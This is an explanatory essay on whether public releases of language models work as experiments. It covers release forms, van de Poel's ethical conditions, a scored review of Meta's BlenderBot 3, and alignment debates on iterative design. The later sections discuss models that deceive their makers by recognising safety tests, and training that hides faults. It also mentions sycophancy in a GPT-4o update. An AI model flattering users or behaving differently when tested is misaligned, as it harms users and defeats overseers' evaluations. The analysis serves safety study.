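# Public releases of language models as experiments, and what makes a failed release informative

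## What it means to treat a release as an experiment

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models, and their makers release new versions to the public several times a year. Some of these releases have failed, meaning that the model behaved badly in public, for example by abusing or flattering its users, and its maker withdrew it, brought back the previous version or sharply restricted what it could do.

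AI companies often say that they learn what is unsafe about a model by releasing it. If they are right, even a failed release has some value, because it helps make the next model better. Whether they are right in a given case depends a good deal on how the company set up the release, and the obvious comparison is with an experiment.

### How a model reaches the public

Engineers first train the model on a very large body of text until it predicts that text well. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's next steps. It is a post-mortem, a maker's published account of what failed, why nobody caught it and what will change. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.) OpenAI shows the base model many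 examples of ideal answers, then has it write its own answers and scores them. Each round of scoring makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the company decides how much each one counts. No engineer writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so the maker has to test the finished model to find out what it does.

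In spring 2025 OpenAI tested candidate models in several stages. Staff ran each candidate through fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced employees chatted with it at length and reported whether anything felt wrong. Safety tests that could block a launch looked mostly for direct harm that a malicious user might do with the model. Tests for deception and invented facts mainly tracked progress and did not block launches. The most capable models also went through red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weak points. Outside organisations do some of this work too, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for involving them. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while the rest kept the old one, and compared ratings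 and patterns of use.

After testing a model, the developer decides who can have access to it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options into six levels, from a model kept inside the organization to one that anyone can copy and rebuild.

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the maker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The developer's own staff | Everything; outsiders see only what the company chooses to show |
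| Staged | A few users first, or everyone but with weaker versions first | Study each stage before starting the next |
| Hosted | People who visit a website or open an app | Watch use, change the model, shut people out |
| Programming interface (API) | Developers whose own software calls the model | Track activity, limit its volume, revoke access |
| Downloadable | Anyone with the file and a strong enough computer | Very little; users can disable the safety filters |
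| Fully open | The same people, who also get the training data and code | Very little |

The best-known staged release is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2019 the company published it in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months, and studied possible misuse between releases. A leak can disrupt a staged release. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the model file, but according to Solaiman, the file leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

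*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still describes release in terms of this gradient. It also discusses "structured access", the researcher Toby Shevlane's term for offering a model only through an interface that the developer controls, so that the developer can monitor use, enforce rules and revoke access. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which determines whether something is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on whether people have the resources and skill to use it. Anyone can download an openly released model that needs a room full of specialised chips, but few people will be able to find its faults.

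Developers usually keep updating a model after they release it. GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, received five major updates in its first year, each involving further training. If an update to a hosted model causes problems, the developer can do a rollback, which replaces the model with its previous version. OpenAI took about 24 hours to do this in April 2025. Developers can't roll back a model if thousands of people have already copied its file.

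### What an experiment needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model gives worse medical advice than the old one. To turn this question into an experiment, the company would write down a prediction, such as no more than one bad answer in a hundred. It would give the new model to randomly chosen users and keep the others on the old one for comparison. Doctors would grade a sample of answers from both groups, and the company would keep a record that others could check. It would also have to be ready to change its mind, which in practice means deciding beforehand what result would stop the launch.

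The comparison is the part people most often leave out. In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1969) argued that governments should try out social programmes, measure the results, and keep or drop the programmes based on what they found. Much of the article is about the errors that follow when a good comparison is missing. In one example, Connecticut cracked down on speeding, traffic deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor announced that the policy had saved 40 lives. But the policy had applied to the whole state at once, so he could compare 1956 only with earlier years. The weather might have been drier in 1956. Deaths also varied from year to year without any crackdown, and the governor had acted after a record high, so the next year was likely to be better anyway. Campbell concluded that the crackdown had some benefit, but the governor's figures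 could not establish how much.

A company is in the governor's position when it launches a model for all its users on one day, or when it patches a chatbot after a terrible week and then sees complaints fall. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway as news coverage faded.

An ordinary launch has some parts of an experiment. There is usually a question, but it tends to be whether people will use the product, and most of the many measurements bear on that. An A/B test supplies a real comparison, but OpenAI lists its measures as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These show what users like, and would not detect bad medical advice that pleased the person who received it. The comparison group also disappears once everyone gets the new version.

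Treating a release as an experiment also requires choosing what to compare it with. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that a chatbot's effect on people depends on what they would have done without it. A mediocre answer can leave someone worse off if they would otherwise have asked a doctor, but perhaps better off if they would have asked nobody. An A/B test between two versions of a chatbot doesn't show how people would have fared without one.

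Releases most often lack a prediction and a readiness to change. Campbell observed that officials promote reforms as though success were certain, and that an administration committed in advance to its reform "cannot tolerate learning of failure". He proposed that they commit to solving the problem instead, for example by trying policy A for five years and moving to policy B if nothing improves. A company that has announced a launch date and promised a better product has made the kind of commitment Campbell warned about. It can still reverse course, but it will be under pressure to interpret ambiguous results favorably.

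Uncontrolled use still has value. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, accepts that research in real settings often lacks control groups, randomisation or a hypothesis, but defends it because laboratory tests also have gaps. They measure only abilities that someone has thought to test for. Their conditions may not resemble those of actual use, and a test meant to measure fairness may measure something else. Some effects, such as lost jobs, do not appear when researchers study a model by itself.

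A public trial (any use of a new system by ordinary people from which somebody hopes to learn) can also reveal failures too rare for any affordable test to find, provided that someone notices them and works out what they mean. If a fault occurs in one conversation in a million, a trial of 100,000 conversations has slightly less than a one-in-ten chance of containing even one case. A hundred million conversations should contain about a hundred.

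### Release as a way of learning, in the makers' words

Companies were making this argument well before ChatGPT. In 2016, Microsoft published an apology after its chatbot Tay posted offensive messages on Twitter. In the apology, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the company took responsibility for not foreseeing what happened. It also said that nobody can predict every way people will misuse such a system, and that developers have to improve it through repeated trials with many people, "often in public forums".

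Microsoft offered this as a principle, and OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives some evidence for it. OpenAI had been letting outside developers use its model GPT-3 since June 2020, at first in a private trial. Its staff had worried most about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The hundreds of actors they stopped were trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, and misuse often came in "different forms than we feared most". People used GPT-3 to write spam for dubious medical products and to play out racist fantasies.

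A footnote describes something closer to an experiment than anything in the main text, because OpenAI had a definite expectation that could fail and revised its view when it did. OpenAI had capped the length of the text its model would produce because it thought propagandists would want long articles. It then ran a pilot of long-form writing and found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. It came to believe that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger.

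The 2022 account is weaker support for releasing models to everyone than it looks. The pilot involved a small number of customers, and OpenAI started GPT-3 with a small user base, so much of the learning came from limited access. The figure of "hundreds of actors" includes only those OpenAI caught, and it means little without the total number of users. OpenAI may well be right that deployment taught it far more than research alone could have, but it had no way to run the two side by side.

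OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest version of the argument. The company writes, "We treat safety as a science", by which it means learning from iterative deployment as well as from theory. Iterative deployment means releasing successive models or updates in steps and using what each step reveals to change the next. The case for it depends on how AI develops. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, to arrive in one jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. If so, a company could learn little about the strong system from the weak ones before it, and the best it could do was practise being careful. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for this reason. It now sees a series of gradually more useful systems, each a fair guide to the next, and on that assumption releasing them helps safety.

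So the argument depends on how closely a model resembles its successor. OpenAI partly concedes this, calling lessons from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It says it may restrict a model to secure settings or trusted users if the risks become unacceptable.

OpenAI's later statements keep the idea but hedge it further. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, calls the worry over GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he counts among the most important things the company has figured out. He adds that iterative deployment is not meant as the only safety strategy. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should become relative to people. The plan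 would require safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would then have to make part of the case for safety before a release, instead of relying only on what they learn from deployment.

Critics object that the users did not volunteer. Linnet Taylor's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation on people who have none of the protections that medical research subjects gained after twentieth-century scandals. Santa Clara University's *This is an experimental blog post* makes the same complaint through parody. In it, scientists release woolly mammoths into city neighbourhoods and porcelain shops because zoo tests would not have given the complete picture, and they look forward to public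 feedback. The other worry is that some failures cannot be undone, and after such a failure there may be no next version to improve.

### Five questions for a failed release

Management researchers call failures worth having "intelligent failures". They produce new knowledge because nobody could have known the right answer in advance. Psych Safety's *Strategies for Learning from Failure*, a summary of a 2011 article by Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School, uses the term, which goes back to *Learning Through Failure* (1992) by Sim Sitkin of Duke University. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, lists five marks of an intelligent failure: new territory, a clear goal, preparation, a scale small enough to limit the damage, and lessons that people share and apply.

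Outsiders can rarely see how well a company prepared for a release or what its real aims were, but they can look for the evidence a well-run experiment would leave. Five questions cover most of that evidence.

1. What did the maker predict? If the company feared this very failure and tested for it, it has learned that the test was faulty. If the failure was on nobody's list, the list was too short. A vague warning that the model may make mistakes is compatible with any outcome and teaches nothing.

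2. Who saw the failure? It might be a tester before launch, the company's own monitoring, or a user who has already come to harm. The answer shows which of the maker's checks worked, and how many people paid for the discovery.

3. What cause did anyone establish? "Users attacked it" and "the update was bad" are descriptions. A cause has better support if the behaviour stops when engineers remove the suspected ingredient and returns when they put it back. This is hard with language models. Mollen points out that a maker cannot redesign one in response to a single bad outcome as it could a toaster, and may have to settle for a recall. A rollback can end the harm while the cause stays unknown.

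4. Whom did the maker tell? Mollen also warns that knowledge about AI systems is collecting inside private companies, where outsiders cannot check or reproduce it. A lesson that stays there does nothing to stop a competitor from repeating the mistake.

5. Did the failure come back? It may return in the same product, in the maker's next model or at another company. A quiet month after a repair is weak evidence, for the reason Campbell gave about the year after a record high. A recurrence says much more: either the diagnosis was wrong or nobody acted on it.

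OpenAI's caps on text length do well on the early questions, though they were not a failed release. The company had a definite expectation, found in a pilot with a few customers that it was wrong, and told the public, if only in a footnote. It reported that the caps had little effect but did not establish why, and it gave no figures that would let an outsider judge whether its revised view served it any better.

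## Conditions proposed for experimenting on the public

The five questions concern what a maker learns from a release. They don't cover whether the maker should have run the trial at all, which matters because ordinary people carry the risk. Philosophers of technology took up that question decades before ChatGPT, and Ibo van de Poel of Delft University of Technology has given the most developed answer. His *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) lists sixteen conditions for trying out a new technology on the public. Some help people learn from the trial and others make it fair to those taking part, and a company can do well on one kind while neglecting the other.

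### Society as a laboratory

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger's 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering* described engineering as social experimentation. Engineers cannot fully predict what a product will do once people use it, so introducing it is partly a test. In 1994 the sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer made a similar argument about the unpredictable risks of what they called real-world experiments. In 2007 a European expert group warned of serious ethical problems if citizens were becoming subjects of experiments "which are not called by name".

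If a launch is an experiment on people, one possible condition is informed consent, which Martin and Schinzinger borrowed from medicine. Van de Poel thinks it fits new technologies badly. A doctor running a drug trial knows who is taking the drug, but nobody can list everyone a new technology will affect. A chatbot, for example, can invent a criminal record for someone who has never used it. Requiring everyone's consent would also let any one person block a technology, however much it would benefit the rest. And the information a sensible person would want before agreeing may not exist yet, because the purpose of the trial is to find it out.

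Martin and Schinzinger recognised part of the difficulty with requiring informed consent. They proposed that engineers publicise what a rational person would need to know, and that a group consent on behalf of others with similar interests and exposure to risk. Van de Poel replies that if the group must be unanimous, any one member can again veto the experiment, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the decision still counts as informed consent.

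### The Collingridge dilemma

One reason to experiment on the public, instead of waiting until the effects are known, is a problem David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a technology early in its life, when they do not yet know how it will affect society, but by the time they know, so much depends on it that they can hardly change it. A company can retrain or withdraw a chatbot in its first week without much trouble. After five years its faults may be plain, but schools may have rewritten their courses around it, and firms may have let go of the staff who used to do the work.

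One option is to predict harms better, so that designers can prevent them while the design can still change. Van de Poel supports the effort but expects surprises anyway. He also worries that forecasters focus on thrilling scenarios, such as the "grey goo" of tiny self-copying robots that eat the planet, and neglect more likely problems. Mollen suggests treating concerns about machine superintelligence as a similar distraction. That example is much less convincing now that OpenAI itself wants limits on superintelligence, and it shows how hard it is to tell in advance which scenarios are distractions.

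The other approach is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and stay able to change course. Van de Poel finds this idea in the philosopher Karl Popper, who preferred small social experiments to revolutions, and in the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought governments mostly have to muddle through. Collingridge came to favour it too, and blamed several costly technical failures on its absence. OpenAI's iterative deployment is a similar approach in a commercial setting.

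Mollen adds reasons why language models need this approach more than most technologies do. Forecasts, like laboratory tests, leave gaps. In the Delphi method, for instance, researchers work towards a consensus among experts about future developments, and one group has used it to predict how language models will affect scientific work. But the effects depend on how schools, offices and hospitals adopt the models, which experts cannot foresee in detail. The models are also opaque. OpenAI's GPT-1 had about 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and GPT-3 had 175 billion, far too many for anyone to work out what the model will do by inspecting them. Larger models sometimes show abilities that smaller ones lacked. Researchers dispute whether these abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how people measure them. Mollen's argument holds either way, because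 nobody has a complete list of what the model can do.

This is a good argument for some real use before anyone declares a model safe, but it does not show that the whole public must get the model on the same day. Most of Mollen's own examples are small, such as New York City's schools trying out models for lesson planning, or the US Department of Defense comparing five models on finding internal information. In another, researchers tested fraudulent emails on 112 Harvard students, and the emails written by people fooled far more students than those written by AI. That was in 2023, and it would be rash to rely on the finding today.

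### The sixteen conditions

Van de Poel built his list from three codes of research ethics: the Nuremberg Code, which followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners; the Declaration of Helsinki, for medical research; and the US government's Common Rule. He found that four principles (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice) covered nearly all the articles in these codes. He then rewrote the rules for technology, where the risks may be unknown and it may be unclear who the subjects are.

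Seven conditions are about avoiding harm. Before launch, the organisers should exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about risks and benefits, such as laboratory and field tests (1). They should monitor data and risks while protecting privacy (2), be able and willing to adapt or stop the trial (3), and contain risks as far as they reasonably can (4). They should scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more (5). They should keep the set-up flexible so that society does not get locked into one technology (6), and avoid experiments that undermine resilience, the capacity to cope with surprises (7).

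Two of van de Poel's conditions come under doing good. It must be reasonable to expect some social benefit (8). The medical codes require the benefits to outweigh the risks, but van de Poel drops this requirement because nobody can weigh the two for a technology whose effects are unknown. There must also be a clear division of responsibility for setting up, running, monitoring, evaluating, adapting and stopping the trial (9). A medical trial has a qualified experimenter in charge, whereas a new technology may involve engineers, companies and governments, with nobody clearly accountable.

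Four more conditions are based on respect for autonomy. The subjects should know about the experiment (10), have some influence over how it runs and ends (12), and be able to withdraw (13). A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment (11), as a substitute for getting every individual's consent. A majority might still sacrifice a few people for the general good, and the conditions on influence and withdrawal are partly meant to prevent that.

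Three of the conditions come under justice. Organisers should leave vulnerable people out, give them extra protection or make sure they particularly benefit (14). They should distribute hazards and benefits fairly (15). Any harm should be reversible, and where it is not, organisers should compensate the people harmed (16).

For van de Poel, each condition is binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and experience may show that some conditions need rewriting. He therefore does not want the list used as a checklist. This flexibility is sensible, but a company that wants to launch could easily claim to have a stronger reason.

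*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025), which van de Poel co-wrote, turns the conditions into specific procedures for testing AI in schools. The procedures become stricter as the software takes over more from the teacher. Researchers would begin with small controlled tests and then run field experiments in larger, representative groups. The procedures recommend this sequence for the lower three of six levels of automation and require it for the upper three, where teachers hand over some of their oversight. Researchers would also register their plan in advance, including why they expect the software to work, who is responsible for what and when they would stop. Ordinary product launches usually lack such a prediction and stopping point. The procedures are a proposal, and Dekker and colleagues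 did not test them in a real trial.

### Learning, fairness and who keeps the results

Van de Poel identifies monitoring (2), gradual scaling (5) and clear responsibilities (9) as the conditions that make learning possible. He lists the ability to adapt or stop (3) under avoiding harm, but in practice it belongs with them, because a company that cannot change anything can only use monitoring to record the damage. Conditions 10 to 16 are mostly about fairness. A company could inform every user, obtain everyone's agreement and compensate anyone it hurt, yet learn nothing because it kept no useful records. It could also learn a lot from a secret experiment on people who would have refused to take part.

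Letting users withhold their conversations can make a release less informative. Those who do so may differ from other users, perhaps because they discuss illness or money, and researchers will then know least about the conversations where mistakes matter most. Consent is worth this loss of information, but whoever analyses the data should remember it.

More surprisingly, none of the sixteen conditions requires anyone to publish what they find. The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to register their studies publicly and publish the results. Van de Poel includes both duties in his table of medical rules but marks them as having no counterpart in his own list. He also does not ask for a comparison group, because he says that learning from a new technology is trial and error rather than hypothesis testing.

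This omission is serious for language models, given Mollen's worry that knowledge about AI is becoming private property. A firm that runs the trials also decides what to investigate, and it may prefer questions whose answers could quickly make money to questions about social harms. Public bodies face the same problem even when they run their own tests. A school system that tries out a company's model may be doing free research for the company, and since it often has only paid access, it cannot correct the faults it finds. As its staff get used to the product, the school system also starts to become locked in to it.

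Ethics rules don't cover most of this work. University researchers generally need approval to study people, while companies often do not, and in a joint project it can be unclear whose rules apply. Mollen points out that a company can collect data that a university could not have collected without consent, and once the data are public, university researchers can use them too. The EU's AI Act is an exception, requiring informed consent, a testing plan and an entry in an EU-wide database for some trials of high-risk systems in real conditions. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents also make some knowledge public, but only after something has gone wrong.

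### Is "experiment" the right word?

Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, thinks it is a mistake to treat new technologies as social experiments. One of his papers is titled *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, and Mollen summarises his objection as the charge that the idea is essentially irrelevant. Van de Poel's reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), describes Peterson as complaining that the proposal would replace the old question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable. The worry is understandable, because if a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers, the advice is bad whether or not anyone calls the launch an experiment.

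One answer, from van de Poel's 2015 framework, is that people often cannot tell at launch whether a technology is acceptable, because that depends on effects nobody has seen yet. They can still check whether the company is watching for harm, whether it is able to stop and whether users know what they are part of. This seems right for unknown effects but is much weaker where the harm is already known. If tests have shown that a model gives dangerous advice, the company should fix it before release, however good the monitoring is. Peterson's question of whether the technology itself is acceptable still has to come first wherever someone can answer it.

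A different complaint, made by Kroes (2015) in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, is that introducing a technology into society is not an experiment in the sense that natural and social scientists give the word. The difference is in how much the experimenter can control, and it is greatest where a system depends on laws and its operators' actions as well as on hardware. For example, a company that releases a chatbot cannot hold news coverage, rival products or its users' habits steady the way a chemist can hold the temperature steady while changing one ingredient.

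Other critics, whom Mollen cites, say that writers have used the word "experiment" so broadly that it explains nothing. Van de Poel's own survey gives them some support, since it finds that scholars have applied the idea to waste sites, sunscreen, nuclear power and even the creation of a European identity. He responds by limiting the term to technologies that people have too little experience of operating to judge their benefits and risks from that experience. A new bridge of a familiar design does not qualify, but Google Glass, the computer worn as spectacles, did. Nuclear power is a mixed case, since engineers have run reactors for more than fifty years but must store the waste for up to 10,000 years.

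Chatbots are mixed in the same way. By 2026 companies have plenty of experience running them, but much less with any particular new model or with how years of daily use affect a person. Van de Poel can therefore answer the charge that he stretches the word "experiment", but only by conceding most of Kroes's point. What he calls an experiment has no single experimenter, no hypothesis and little control. The word is still worth keeping if it leads people to impose conditions they would otherwise skip, but whether it does is an open question. According to Oxford University Press's chapter summary for Peterson's engineering ethics textbook, nobody has formally tested the proposal in institutional form.

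### BlenderBot 3 against the sixteen conditions

On 5 August 2022 Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website and said the purpose was research. The chatbot could search the internet and remember earlier parts of a conversation. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, say they wanted public users because paid testers follow instructions, so their conversations may not resemble what people would choose to talk about. BlenderBot 3 was not a failed release, since Meta kept the site open, whereas it withdrew its science-writing model Galactica within days of its release that November. The case is still useful because Meta described the trial in unusual detail.

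The scores below are a judgement based on Meta's papers, and several of them are debatable.

| Condition | What Meta did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn | Ran standard safety tests and paid people to chat with the bot first | Met |
| 2. Monitoring, with privacy | Put feedback buttons on every message, paid reviewers to grade a sample, removed identifying details | Met |
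| 3. Able and willing to adapt or stop | Controlled the website, but published no stopping rule | Partly |
| 4. Contained risks | Filtered both sides of the conversation; people could still get past the filters | Partly |
| 5. Deliberate scaling | Ran a small advertised trial, then opened the site to all US adults | Partly |
| 6. Flexibility, no lock-in | Could change the website, but not the two smaller models it let anyone download | Partly |
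| 7. Resilience | Did not discuss it | Unclear |
| 8. Expected social benefit | Offered data and models to outside researchers | Met |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Ran the trial itself and gave a contact address; did not say who would decide to stop | Partly |
| 10. Informed subjects | Showed a cover page, terms, a page on risks and a permanent banner | Met |
| 11. Democratic approval | Decided by itself, following a published framework for releases | Not met |
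| 12. Influence for subjects | Used people's ratings in training; gave them no say over the design or the ending | Partly |
| 13. Withdrawal | Let users leave or untick data sharing; could not recall data already published | Partly |
| 14. Vulnerable people | Admitted adults only and prepared messages about self-harm; did no other screening | Partly |
| 15. Fair distribution | Exposed US users to the risks and shared the data with researchers in general | Partly |
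| 16. Reversal or compensation | Programmed the bot to apologise after a complaint | Not met |

Meta informed users well. Visitors had to accept terms that allowed Meta to publish their conversations, and a banner warned them throughout that the bot had faults. The box for agreeing to share was ticked by default, which is weak consent, but users could see it throughout the conversation. Meta did badly on approval and compensation, as almost any company would, since no public body existed to approve such a trial.

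The trial's most unusual step, which van de Poel does not require, was releasing data. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, published about 5.9 million messages from the trial and 154,000 pieces of feedback, so that outsiders could check the team's conclusions or draw their own.

Meta also used labelled messages from the trial to train a new safety filter. The original filter, which the team had trained largely on conversations with paid workers, scored 51 out of 100 at spotting unsafe messages from the live site, on a measure that penalises both missed messages and false alarms. The new filter scored 98. The gap exaggerates the improvement, because the old filter had already blocked the unsafe replies it could recognise, leaving in the data only those it had missed. Xu and colleagues say that performance on older public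 tests was unaffected. Their figures support this for three of the four tests, but on the other, a set of deliberately tricky messages, the score fell from 86 to 79.

They also tested whether the improvement in the chatbot itself came from the real conversations. Adding other public conversation data to a small version of the model did not help. An automatic grader approved 82.9% of its replies, compared with 83.3% before. When they added conversations from the live site, sorted into good and bad replies, approval rose to 90.4%. This result is weak evidence on its own because the same grader had sorted the replies. But paid reviewers then compared the full-sized models on 213 real conversations and rated 94.4% of the retrained model's replies as good, up from 85.3%, which is more direct evidence than most releases provide that public use supplied something the laboratory lacked.

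Retraining improved the small model's replies but did not make them safer in the most hostile conversations, where 59.8% were safe, compared with 64.2% for the original model. The safe share rose above 99% only after the team added separate training on when to change the subject and when not to.

Users were poor monitors. They marked about 0.1% of the bot's messages as inappropriate, while paid reviewers who graded a sample put the figure at 1.1%. Of the messages users did mark, the reviewers judged nearly half to be perfectly good. *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) partly explains the low reporting rate. Its interviews with 40 people who tried the bot found that giving feedback meant breaking off the conversation, which people who were enjoying themselves did not want to do. Meta could correct for this because it had paid for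 independent grading, whereas a company that counted only complaints would have missed most of the inappropriate messages.

Meta started small, as van de Poel advises, but its trial before the launch misled it too. It had advertised the bot to a limited number of people, who had not yet read about it in the news and who seldom abused it or set off the safety filter. The launch brought news stories and social media posts, and large numbers of visitors wanted to argue about divisive politics, Facebook and its chief executive. In about a quarter of the conversations that Xu and colleagues analysed, the filter flagged more than 5% of the messages. They suspect that the site's design also mattered, because most people had behaved in an earlier online game that awarded points for playing a character well.

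## Arguments over when trial and error works

Meta could improve BlenderBot 3 because its reviewers could see what was wrong with the replies. John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), doubts that the most dangerous faults will be as easy to see.

Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that if this loop works for advanced AI, humanity probably survives, because people can fix the problems they see or at least avoid making them worse. He concludes that most of the danger lies in the cases where the loop fails, and that anyone who wants to reduce the danger should concentrate on those cases.

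This is fairly modest advice about where to spend effort, and it could be right even if the loop failed only one time in twenty. But Wentworth also believes that relying on the loop is almost certain to fail for artificial general intelligence. That much stronger claim rests on his account of how the loop fails.

### How the loop could fail

Trial and error works only if people survive the first error. If a system's abilities rise suddenly, the design in use then has to be right the first time, and experience with weaker systems may not carry over. By contrast, OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on each model being a fair guide to the next.

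A system might also behave well in order to deceive its makers. Suppose a trustworthy model passes a safety test 99% of the time, while a deceptive one, which recognises the test, passes 98% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is trustworthy by 99/98, or about 1.01. Even a hundred independent passes in a row would less than triple the odds. The makers could repeat trial and error for years, collecting good results that barely distinguish the two kinds of model.

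Wentworth mentions sudden jumps and deception only briefly, since his readers already know about them, and spends most of the essay on simpler failures. In one of his examples, a software executive pays developers for every change that reduces the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon stop their programs from reporting errors. The dashboard improves, but customers have the same trouble as before, and the faults aren't fixed because nobody sees them.

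Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, works the same way. It removes some faults that the judges notice, but it also favours faults they consistently overlook, even in a weak model with no intention to deceive. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it is the only one he knows that actively makes problems harder to see. But training for approval doesn't always hide the faults it produces. The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update was obvious enough that users complained within days.

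Sometimes nobody knows what to look for when testing. Wentworth imagines asking a future model for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The design works and he shares it online, but he never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. Testing whether the generator worked would not have led him to ask. Asking the model what to worry about helps only if people can check its answer, and they may lack the background knowledge to check it.

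His example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly while slowly damaging people's brains. A laboratory test of an engine could not have shown the damage. It became apparent only after decades of large-scale use, which was also what caused it. This is close to the worst form of the Collingridge dilemma, and it counts against the view that a public trial will always reveal faults in time.

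He also borrows a worry from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and count which ones work. That count doesn't help someone who wants Bob to decide well whether he *should* vote for Alice, because a message that misled him could win his vote as easily as one that informed him. Trial and error improves whatever people measure, and in alignment they don't yet know how to measure what they want.

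These failures matter more when the damage is quick and permanent. *Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the danger of superintelligence to a combination of three properties: it could harm billions of people quickly, could be very different from its predecessors, and would be hard to alter once people had it. A company can usually learn from an abusive chatbot on its own website because the chatbot has none of these properties.

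### Is failure all or nothing?

One commenter on Wentworth's essay accused him of a false dichotomy. The essay sorts possible futures into those where trial and error works and those where it fails, but trial and error can work to varying degrees. RLHF, for example, fixes some problems and hides others. If it fixes more than it hides, it could turn a narrow failure into a narrow success.

If each round of release and repair removes half of the remaining serious faults, about 3% are left after five rounds and about 0.1% after ten. Whether five rounds are enough depends on how much damage the remaining 3% can do and on whether there is time for more. Another commenter made the similar point that a very sudden jump in capability allows no rounds, while gradual progress allows some number before a deadline that nobody knows. The faults may also change as the systems become more capable, so that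 each round partly deals with a new problem.

Wentworth answered that in futures where the loop works, it works without help from alignment researchers, because customers complain, engineers file bug reports, and companies fix what loses them money. Extra research on RLHF would make the difference only if these commercial fixes fell just short and a little more of the same kind of work were enough. He considers that range of cases too narrow to matter.

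Wentworth's critic seems to have the stronger argument, at least about releases. Ordinary commercial feedback is less automatic than Wentworth suggests. Without its paid reviewers, Meta would have missed most of BlenderBot's inappropriate messages. How much a company learns from a release depends partly on what it decides to record and check, so there are probably many cases between a feedback loop that works by itself and one that cannot work at all.

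### Getting the first critical attempt right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of superintelligence, has long argued that people must align AI correctly on the first critical attempt, meaning the first time they run a system powerful enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. After an ordinary engineering failure, people can investigate and build a better version, but nobody would survive this kind of failure to do that.

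Christiano accepts that such an attempt must succeed, but objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the separate claim that people can learn nothing useful from earlier failures. A parachute must open the first time a person jumps with it, but its designers can test it with weighted dummies for years beforehand. Similarly, researchers can build small models with deliberate faults, test whether their methods detect the faults, and study what happens inside a model.

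The parachute comparison makes AI testing look more reliable than it is, because a capable model, unlike a dummy, may recognise a test and behave differently in real use. Christiano's reply still holds in a weaker form. Experiments before the critical attempt can teach researchers a lot, provided they also find out when the results carry over to real use.

Christiano also sees a difficulty that lies mostly with institutions rather than experiments. When a bridge collapses, its builders have to deal with the cause, but a worrying result in a small test model doesn't force anyone to act. Researchers can disagree over whether the result resembles the real danger, and a company can carry on building. He therefore thinks the need to get the critical attempt right makes the job much harder for institutions than for science. One commenter who broadly agrees with Christiano adds that there will probably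 be no single critical attempt.

Trial and error can take at least two forms: fixing faults that appear among real users after a public release, and fixing faults that researchers have planted or provoked in the laboratory. Wentworth's doubts about the first do not automatically apply to the second. Researchers who plant a deception know it is there and can measure how often they catch it, which nobody can do with a deception that arises by itself in a public model. Engineers can also test the parts of a system separately, with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones.

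### Could a very careful team iterate its way to safety?

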